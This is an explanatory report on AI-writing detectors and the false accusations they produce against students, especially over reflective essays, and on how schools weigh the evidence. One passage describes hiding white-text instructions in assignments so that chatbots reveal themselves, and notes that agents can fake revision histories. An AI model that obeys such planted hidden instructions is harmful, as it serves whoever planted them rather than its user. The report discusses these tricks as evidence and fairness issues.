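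Bergin doesn't say whether the assignment was reflective. Bergin reports that the university also wrongly accused a trainee paramedic, whose essay Turnitin rated as 84 per cent AI, but doesn't say whether that essay was reflective either. He handed over dozens of pages of evidence. When he asked for the university's evidence, it sent him a second copy of his essay without Turnitin's highlighting. In emails that Bergin saw, staff asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories, a practice the university says it has dropped. The paramedic student complied because he feared having to pay to repeat the unit.

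Internal documents suggest that the university registered nearly 6,000 suspected misconduct cases in 2024, about 90 per cent of them related to AI. The university calls those figures "substantially overstated" but says it dismissed about a quarter of all referrals. If the total and the dismissal rate were both right, it would have dismissed around 1,500 cases that year. Some students may have used AI but had their cases dismissed for lack of evidence, and the university may have found some innocent students guilty.

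The university also says it immediately dismissed any case resting on Turnitin alone, but Bergin's documents indicate that it regularly relied on Turnitin as the only evidence. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025.

### How many students say it has happened to them?

Nobody has a count of false accusations. The nearest thing is a spring 2024 survey of 1,045 American teenagers that Madden, Calvin and colleagues carried out for the nonprofit Common Sense Media (*The Dawn of the AI Era*, 2024). Ten per cent said at least one teacher had flagged their work as AI-generated when it wasn't. The figure was 20 per cent among Black teenagers, 10 per cent among Latino teenagers and 7 per cent among white teenagers.

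The report describes the 10 per cent as a share of all teenagers. But according to the notes to its chart, only 771 of them answered this question, because the survey didn't put it to those whose teachers had never mentioned AI. If none of the others had ever been falsely flagged, the share of all teenagers would be nearer 7 per cent. The answers are also self-reported. Some students may have used AI and denied it, even in a confidential survey, or thought their use of Grammarly didn't count. Others may have lost marks over a false flag without learning why.

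The gap between Black and white teenagers is statistically significant and worrying whatever its cause, but it doesn't measure bias in the software alone. Madden and colleagues suggest that detectors and the way teachers use them may be making existing inequalities in school discipline worse, and the survey can't separate those two causes. Of the students who reported a false flag, 27 per cent said that nobody had put their work through a detector, so the accusation came from a teacher's own suspicion. Black teenagers were also more than twice as likely as the others to say that teachers had asked them to use AI for help with writing, which may lead to more disputes about how much help was too much. A less biased detector would therefore not necessarily close the gap.

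The advocacy coordinator of Toronto Metropolitan University's students' union reported that about 120 of roughly 400 student consultations between May and December 2025 concerned alleged AI use (Randfield, 2026, *Increased academic misconduct cases attributed to AI use*). That figure includes all accusations of AI use, no doubt many of them correct.

Newby, Olmsted and the first student in the ombudsman's summaries are all autistic. Detectors may wrongly flag autistic students more often, and there is modest evidence of this from an old detector. Autistic students' cases may also be more visible because a diagnosis gives a student a ready explanation for an unusual style, and perhaps a family or support service that is used to arguing with institutions.

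### Writing for the detector

Nobody seems to have followed a group of falsely accused students to measure stress, delayed degrees or lost jobs. Many accounts describe how students changed the way they write, and these are fairly consistent.

Olmsted began recording her screen while she worked, moved her writing to Google Docs and tried to change her vocabulary and syntax. Ostovitz now runs every piece of homework through several detectors and rewrites the sentences they flag, which adds about half an hour to each assignment. Nathan Mendoza, a chemical engineering student whom Davalos and Yin interviewed, says he now spends most of his time on an assignment rewording it to avoid a false flag, and thinks the result reads worse. Another student, Kaitlyn Abellar, removed Grammarly from her computer. Some students record their screens for hours while they do homework, according to The Star's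 *A new headache for honest students* (2025), a reprint of the story about Burrell.

Students who record their writing process at least have evidence of their work. Rewording a text to avoid being flagged is less useful, because the school's detector may still flag a text that passed the one the student used at home.

Students don't always stop worrying once they are cleared. Muhlbauer's *Writing Under Surveillance* describes a student at LaGuardia Community College in New York whose instructor thought a paper was too polished to match the student's spoken English. The student admitted to revising it with Grammarly, denied generating it with AI and offered the version history. The instructor dropped the matter but warned the student about Grammarly and the thesaurus. In the same post, a student at Hunter College fears that revising a long paper to satisfy a detector would make it less mature.

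Replacing words because a detector highlighted them must be especially damaging to reflective work, because the exercise is for students to find the words that fit what happened to them.

### When the writing is about the student's own life

A student accused of using AI for a reading summary is accused of not doing the reading or the writing. If the essay describes a mistake on a hospital ward or a favourite band, the student may also take the accusation to mean that their memories and tastes sound generic. "Why would I use AI to write something that I like talking about?" Ostovitz asked NPR. She called the accusations "mentally exhausting".

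Students can find a flag hurtful even when they aren't punished. In a KALW radio report (2025), a student named Kaitleen felt "kind of offended" when her teacher told her to rewrite a flagged essay, although she could still get a good grade for it. In *Artificially generated accusations*, an article in the school newspaper The Vanguard, a student recalls crying after her teacher said that a detector had rated 70 per cent of her paper as AI. The teacher checked the revision history and cleared her, but she still found it "very invalidating" because he had been able to see all the hours she had spent. Hers was a research paper, so this kind of hurt isn't confined to personal writing. It is reasonable to guess that a flag hurts more when the writing is personal, but very little testimony supports this.

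Personal writing may be harder to defend, though. If the student nurse were accused of using AI to write her essay about the dialysis alarm, an editing history could show that she typed it over two evenings, but not that she had felt anxious or that the lesson she drew was her own. To support those claims, she would have to talk to a panel of strangers about a bad day at work, and perhaps ask Denise to confirm it.

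The idiosyncratic version of her essay has details that someone could check, such as the ward, the bay and the colleague who silenced the alarm. The formulaic version has almost none, and a student who has removed names to protect a patient's privacy will have even fewer. So the honest students whose reflections are most likely to look machine-made may also have the fewest checkable details to support their claim that they wrote them.

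## How should a school treat a flag, and what can a student show?

Some academics want schools to stop using AI detectors. Others would let a teacher treat a flag as a reason to talk to the student, but not as proof. One can also argue for relying on the most accurate detectors, as long as the school first decides how many false positives it will tolerate. A school could combine the last two approaches by limiting how often its detector flags honest work and refusing to punish anyone for a flag alone.

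### Stop using detectors

In *Heads we win, tails you lose*, Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026), seven Australian education staff, make the fullest case that schools should stop using detectors. They accept that spam filters and other useful tools also work with probabilities. But anyone can open an email and see whether it is spam, while a teacher usually can't find out who wrote a flagged essay. Teachers who search the essay for confirmation tend to find it, because once a detector has made them suspicious, they notice the em dashes and the word "delve" and overlook personal details that suggest the student wrote it.

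This is a strong objection to trusting a flag on one disputed essay, but a weaker objection to detectors in general, because researchers can measure false positives on essays written before ChatGPT, even if students' writing has changed a little since then.

Bassett and colleagues argue that even a detector with no false positives would be unfair. In their example, it flags 23 of 50 scientific reports, all correctly, but passes another 11 that AI wrote from start to finish. The school then punishes the students who were worst at hiding their AI use and gives the other 11 students marks they didn't earn.

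The usual alternative is to change the assignments. HEPI's *Catching the wrong students*, from a British higher education think tank, recommends staged submissions and oral defences. Times Higher Education's *Business schools bring back oral defences as student AI use rises* (2026) reports that some deans are trying new methods. *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) cites research for England's higher education regulator that found students could use AI to complete many assessments to a high standard with little engagement.

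Until a course changes its assignments, though, switching off the detector puts honest students at a disadvantage. *Berkley Professor stops grading homework over AI* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that Richard Borcherds, a mathematician at Berkeley, no longer marks homework for correctness because doing so encourages students to use AI and "penalizes students for honesty". A student who spends two evenings on an honest but clumsy reflection may get a lower mark than a classmate who spent two minutes on a prompt. If employers stop trusting the degree, the honest student loses out along with the classmate who cheated.

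Greenwood also cites a survey of more than 95,000 students at 20 American public universities, in which 9 per cent said they had used AI to cheat. Kumar (2026), in *AI Is Killing Higher Ed. Here's How to Save It*, points out that the data are from spring 2024, when chatbots were much worse at coursework. The current figure is probably higher. A falsely accused student is at least notified and can appeal, but a student who loses a prize or a place to an undetected cheat may never know.

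### Use a flag to open a conversation

Turnitin warns teachers in every report not to use its AI score as the sole basis for action against a student, according to Minnesota State University Moorhead's *Turnitin has released a new AI detection tool*. In DailyAI's *US colleges discourage use of Turnitin's AI detection feature*, Turnitin's chief product officer, Annie Chechitelli, says that the tool shouldn't penalise students automatically.

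The best argument for this approach is that a teacher with 150 essays from an online course can't investigate them all, and flags help them choose which to check. In the Washington State University Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, staff describe the detector as a "useful checkpoint" that prompts them to compare an essay with the student's earlier work. *AI Detection and Accountability*, a chapter for university teachers, gives detection a similar role in courses where teachers have already told students what AI use is allowed.

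A flag is hard to resolve when the student denies using AI in the conversation and the teacher has no evidence besides the score. *AI Detectors*, a guidance page from the University of Kentucky's teaching centre, warns of automation bias, the tendency to treat a machine's output as more authoritative than it is, even among people who know the machine's limits.

In *Moral Lessons From the Demoralized*, Collins (2026), who teaches ethics, describes running every final essay through Pangram and emailing each student whose essay was rated at least 60 per cent AI-generated. The emails were neutral in tone and offered a choice between rewriting the essay and accepting a C. Several students protested that they had written their essays themselves, and Collins "felt terrible" and started researching Pangram's accuracy. Despite the neutral tone, Collins had set the penalty based on the score before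 hearing from the students. A teacher who wants a real conversation should know beforehand what the student could say or show to end the matter.

### Set a cap on false positives

Jabarian and Imas propose that a school first set a policy cap on false accusations, such as no more than 0.5 per cent of human texts flagged. It then adjusts each detector's threshold until the detector meets the cap on a sample of relevant writing, and compares detectors by how much AI text they miss. The shared cap gives the school a common standard even though a score of 0.9 may mean different things in two detectors.

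In Jabarian and Imas's tests, Pangram missed only about 1 per cent of the texts from most AI models, even under the strictest cap on false positives, 0.01 per cent. GPTZero and Originality.ai missed far more under that cap but improved a good deal when it rose to 1 per cent. Jabarian and Imas consider caps of 0.5 to 1 per cent reasonable and advise a conservative one in education.

A school should be careful about relying on a false-positive cap. With 1,992 human texts, a detector can meet a cap of 0.01 per cent only by wrongly flagging none of them, and a detector with a true error rate of about 0.15 per cent, fifteen times the cap, could still do that. The cap also applies to the average rate across all texts, so a detector could meet it while repeatedly flagging a few students. A school that sets reflective assignments would need to test whether the detector meets the cap on reflective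 essays, and repeat the test after each update. Jabarian and Imas recommend regular published audits, like the stress tests that regulators run on banks.

They also expect a conservative cap to protect students who use tools like Grammarly. That seems doubtful for tools that rewrite sentences. Pangram flagged none of their human texts at an ordinary cut-off of 0.5, so a school could meet a strict cap without raising the cut-off. But at that same cut-off, Pangram flagged most of the older abstracts that Karr and colleagues rewrote with a model.

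Recent results support this position. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram 4.1 on 9,687 English documents that the researchers were confident people had written, and it flagged none of them. One of the researchers works for Pangram. *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, by a professor, tested coursework instead, and Pangram rated all 278 reading responses from before ChatGPT as human. With a sample that small, the true error rate could still be about 1 per cent, but reading responses are closer to what students hand in every week.

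The strongest reason to prefer a capped detector is that teachers' hunches can be wrong too. The educators Wraith and colleagues tested couldn't reliably tell students' reflections from AI ones, and a school seldom knows how often its own teachers are wrong. Teachers will still suspect students if a school bans detectors, so the school is partly choosing between a risk of false accusation that it has measured and one that it hasn't.

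### What universities have done

Several American universities have stopped using AI detectors. In *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023), Vanderbilt University complained that Turnitin had switched its detector on with less than 24 hours' notice and had not explained how it worked. Vanderbilt had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, so a false positive rate of 1 per cent would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers.

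Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) quotes similar statements from other universities. Yale's teaching centre "doesn't endorse the use of AI detection software" and has disabled Turnitin's AI feature. Cornell thinks it "unlikely that detection technologies will provide a workable solution". HEPI reports that UCLA and UC San Diego gave up AI detection in 2024, the University of Waterloo in Canada in September 2025 and Curtin University in Australia in January 2026, but that British universities have not followed.

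In August, after five months of work, an ad hoc committee at MIT (2026) issued a report on AI in teaching and research training. It found that AI can give credible responses to almost any written assignment in the undergraduate curriculum, according to The Next Web's *MIT report says AI can complete almost any undergraduate assignment it sets*. If that is right, a student who wants to cheat on a take-home reflection can do so easily, whatever the school decides about detectors.

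Washington State University ended its contract for Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. In a memo explaining the decision to instructors, the vice provost, Bill Davis, wrote that the university had used Turnitin on 148,547 assessments in autumn 2024. He estimated that at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, almost 1,485 of them "were likely flagged" by mistake (Davis (2026), *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*). Nobody counted the errors, and the estimate assumes both the 1 per cent rate and that every assessment was human-written. If AI had written a tenth of the assessments, the same rate would give about 1,340 errors. Turnitin aims for a rate below 1 per cent, so the true number could be much lower.

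Davis also reports that a third of all the AI cases before its hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's result had come without any supporting evidence. The boards found only that there wasn't enough evidence against these students, which doesn't establish that the students had written their own work. The university's rules prohibit cases that rest on a detector alone. If that rule was already in force, it protected the students from a penalty but not from a hearing and months of worry.

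Some of the university's teachers objected to the decision. They had received no warning, and the change came mid-semester because the subscription was up for renewal. They also pointed out that Davis was largely blaming the software for a use the university had already banned. That is fair, but a rule that instructors broke often enough to account for a third of the hearings wasn't working well. Their question about workload is harder to answer. Teachers of online, writing-heavy courses can't easily switch to supervised exams, and redesigning their assessments, as Davis advises, adds to their work.

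Other institutions still pay for detection. Local News Matters found that California State University's campuses together spent an extra $163,000 on Turnitin's AI detector in 2025.

### Who has to prove what?

A school first needs to define what it is trying to prove. Palmer (2026), in *What's Really Fueling Higher Ed's AI "Witch Hunt"?*, reports that academics still don't agree on where acceptable AI help ends and dishonesty begins. If the rules don't specify whether students may use a chatbot to correct their grammar, a panel can't decide whether a student who did so broke them, even with a full record of what happened.

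The burden of proof normally lies with the school. In practice it often shifts to the student, because a panel may treat an unanswered accusation as true. Some schools shift it openly. Bassett and colleagues quote a rule at Brewton-Parker Christian University that "students are responsible for proving [the] originality" of their work. A student who wrote an essay alone, with no drafts, may have no way to prove this.

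Many universities decide cases on the balance of probabilities, meaning that misconduct must be more likely than not. Bassett and colleagues argue that a detector score can never meet this standard, even when combined with other detectors, typical AI phrases, a change in style or missing drafts. As a claim about probability, this goes too far. In their own example, a detector catches 90 per cent of AI papers and flags 1 per cent of human ones. A flagged paper is then more likely than not to be AI-written if AI wrote more than about one paper in ninety. They reply that nobody knows the true share, but a panel can be fairly sure that it is higher than one in ninety without knowing the exact figure.

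A school has better reasons not to convict a student on a detector score. The standard of proof applies to whether the student broke the rule, but the score describes only the text. A score also gives the student no specific evidence to answer, such as the matching source in a plagiarism case, so a student told that an essay is "87 per cent AI" can only deny it.

For this reason, a ban on using the score alone is sensible but too easy to satisfy. A teacher can add that the essay seems too polished, or that a second detector agrees, and call it further evidence. A more useful test is whether the additional evidence would still suggest misconduct without the flag. An invented reference would, and Bassett and colleagues note that submitting one is misconduct whoever or whatever invented it. A voluntary, detailed admission would too. It doesn't show that the detector is reliable, as they rightly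 say, but it is good evidence about that student. An admission is much weaker evidence if the school offered a lighter penalty for it.

Some teachers hide an instruction in the assignment to get independent evidence of AI use. Faulkner University has suggested using white text to ask for a metaphor that links photosynthesis to a baseball team's World Series win. An essay that includes the metaphor is strong evidence that someone pasted the question into a chatbot. But the trick stops working once students or models can detect it, and a student who uses a screen reader might hear the instruction and follow it in good faith. Kentucky's teaching centre strongly discourages these traps because they damage trust.

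Teachers also ask chatbots whether AI wrote an essay. Bassett and colleagues dismiss this, arguing that language models can't recognise their own output. That was reasonable advice for older models, but Desai and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97 per cent of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human ones. It performed about as well as Pangram. Chatbots' answers also include reasons in plain language, which a student could at least dispute.

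However, the reasons a chatbot gives may not be the ones that determine its verdict. About a tenth of Claude Opus 5.5's explanations for fully human texts included the argument that a date in the text showed it was written before chatbots existed. But when the researchers changed every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents, the verdicts hardly changed. A school should therefore treat a chatbot's opinion as another detector result, even though it comes with an explanation.

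Students usually can't see Turnitin's AI report unless a teacher shows it to them. Davis gives this as a reason for ending the contract, since students can't raise a problem before the teacher finds it. One argument for hiding the score before submission is that a cheat who could see it would keep rewording until it fell, but this no longer applies after an accusation. The student should then get the whole report, including the highlighted sentences and the detector's version, in time to prepare a reply. The English ombudsman has upheld complaints partly because universities withheld their evidence.

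### What a student can show

A version history, which Google Docs keeps automatically, is usually the best evidence because it records how the text grew. An essay typed and revised over several days looks very different there from one pasted in all at once. But a student who drafts in another program or a phone's notes app and then copies the essay into the required document leaves the same trace as one who cheated. When Collins found that the first ten essays in a batch consisted largely of pasted paragraphs, the students got 48 hours to explain themselves. Six replied, none with a convincing defence, so the suspicion was probably right in that class, though it wouldn't be in every class.

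Students can fake a writing history by retyping a chatbot's essay or by using an AI agent. Bassett and colleagues warn that agents can now write and revise a document over time, leaving a record that looks human. They don't report a test of this, though current agents can easily do it. Faked evidence can still be exposed. One of Kumar's students offered a ChatGPT log as proof that the chatbot had only commented on a finished draft, but the log showed that the conversation had begun after Kumar confronted the student.

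If a school wants drafts or a version history, it should say so in the assignment. Bassett and colleagues consider it unfair to penalise students for not keeping records nobody asked for, and a missing history isn't evidence of guilt. They also worry that students will write more cautiously if they know someone may inspect every keystroke. For reflective writing this could defeat the purpose, since cautious reflection is likely to be formulaic, and formulaic prose may be more likely to be flagged.

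Notes and plans are useful evidence, but a student can easily write them afterwards, so they are more convincing if another person received them at the time. An email to a tutor with a half-finished draft, or a tutor's dated comments on it, is hard to fake later. Clean results from other detectors are much weaker evidence, because a student can try ten detectors and show the panel only the best result.

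Earlier writing can help a student challenge a flag. If the same detector flags an essay that the student certainly wrote without AI, it may well be misjudging the student's style. For most new students, work they wrote by hand under supervision is a better choice than work from before ChatGPT, because an 18-year-old starting university in 2026 was about 14 when ChatGPT came out.

A panel can also compare the disputed essay with the student's earlier work to see whether the same person seems to have written both, but this is riskier. Bassett and colleagues point out that writing changes with practice, feedback, illness and the task, and that someone who already suspects a student will notice differences more than similarities. A reflection on a hospital placement should sound different from a pharmacology report by the same student. A fairer comparison would use several pieces in the same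 genre and mix them with classmates' work, so that the reader doesn't know which ones the accused student wrote.

On the available evidence, software can't yet identify a typical student as the author of an essay from its style. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 could name the author of 55 per cent of about 15,000 unpublished, anonymous reviews for a machine learning conference from the text alone. It also identified the username behind 69 per cent of comments by very active Reddit users. But the models relied on what they had learned about these people in training, not on samples of their writing. Claude Opus 5.5 was right less than 2 per cent of the time for authors it reported no knowledge of. Most students have published far too little for this to work, so a model's failure to recognise a student's style isn't evidence of who wrote the essay. The experiment also didn't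 test whether a model can match an essay to five earlier ones by the same student.

An oral account is the hardest evidence to fake, but it tests understanding more directly than authorship. A student who has studied a chatbot's essay carefully can discuss it well. An honest student may do badly because of anxiety, a disability, limited spoken English or the months that have passed since the deadline. Bassett and colleagues accept that a teacher may ask students to talk about their work as part of the assessment, and may fail a student who refuses. But they argue that once an investigation begins, the student has a right to silence, and the panel shouldn't treat silence as a sign of guilt. A short conversation with every student about every reflection avoids this problem because it is part of the assessment, though it takes a lot of a teacher's time.

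### When the essay is about the student's own life

Reflective work seems easy to check by conversation, because the author experienced the events described. The student nurse could say what happened after Denise silenced the alarm, where she was standing and what she told her supervisor. Someone who had asked a chatbot to invent a placement would have to make up the answers. Consistent details that weren't in the essay are good evidence that the event took place.

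A real memory is much weaker evidence about who wrote the essay. A student can live through an event, give a chatbot the facts, including Mr Adeyinka's name and the hosepipe, and submit what it writes. Desai and colleagues classify such writing separately, as human ideas in AI prose. In a sample of 860 documents, Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to a person in 99 per cent of such cases, but identified the prose as AI-written in only 81 per cent. The documents weren't student reflections, but a panel needs to make the same distinction. A real memory matters a great deal if the rule is that students must do their own reflecting, but very little if the rule is that they must write every sentence.

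Questioning students about the experience they described can also harm them. Students write reflections about bereavement, illness, assault and mistakes that hurt a patient. They may have agreed to share the story with one trusted teacher, not with a panel that can expel them. A student who accepts a zero to avoid describing the experience again has not admitted to using AI.

The documents carry similar risks, because a version history shows what the writer deleted, which might be a patient's real name or a paragraph about the student's own mental health. A panel could ask the student to scroll through the history in a meeting rather than demand a copy. Privacy is at risk even earlier, when a teacher runs the reflection through a detector. Kentucky's teaching centre warns that unusual personal experiences can identify a student even when the teacher has removed the name, so pasting a reflection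 into an outside website may disclose private information. Davis adds that in the United States this could break the law on student records and perhaps the law on health information.

Questions about the writing are usually more relevant and less intrusive. A panel can ask the student nurse why she started with the bay number, what she cut to meet the word limit, or which sentence was hardest to write. She can answer these without describing how she felt on the ward. Some honest students won't remember, especially months later, and a well-prepared cheat could rehearse the answers. But if a student says she cut a paragraph about her grandmother's microwave because it sounded silly, and can then find it in the version history, the panel has two pieces of evidence that support each other.
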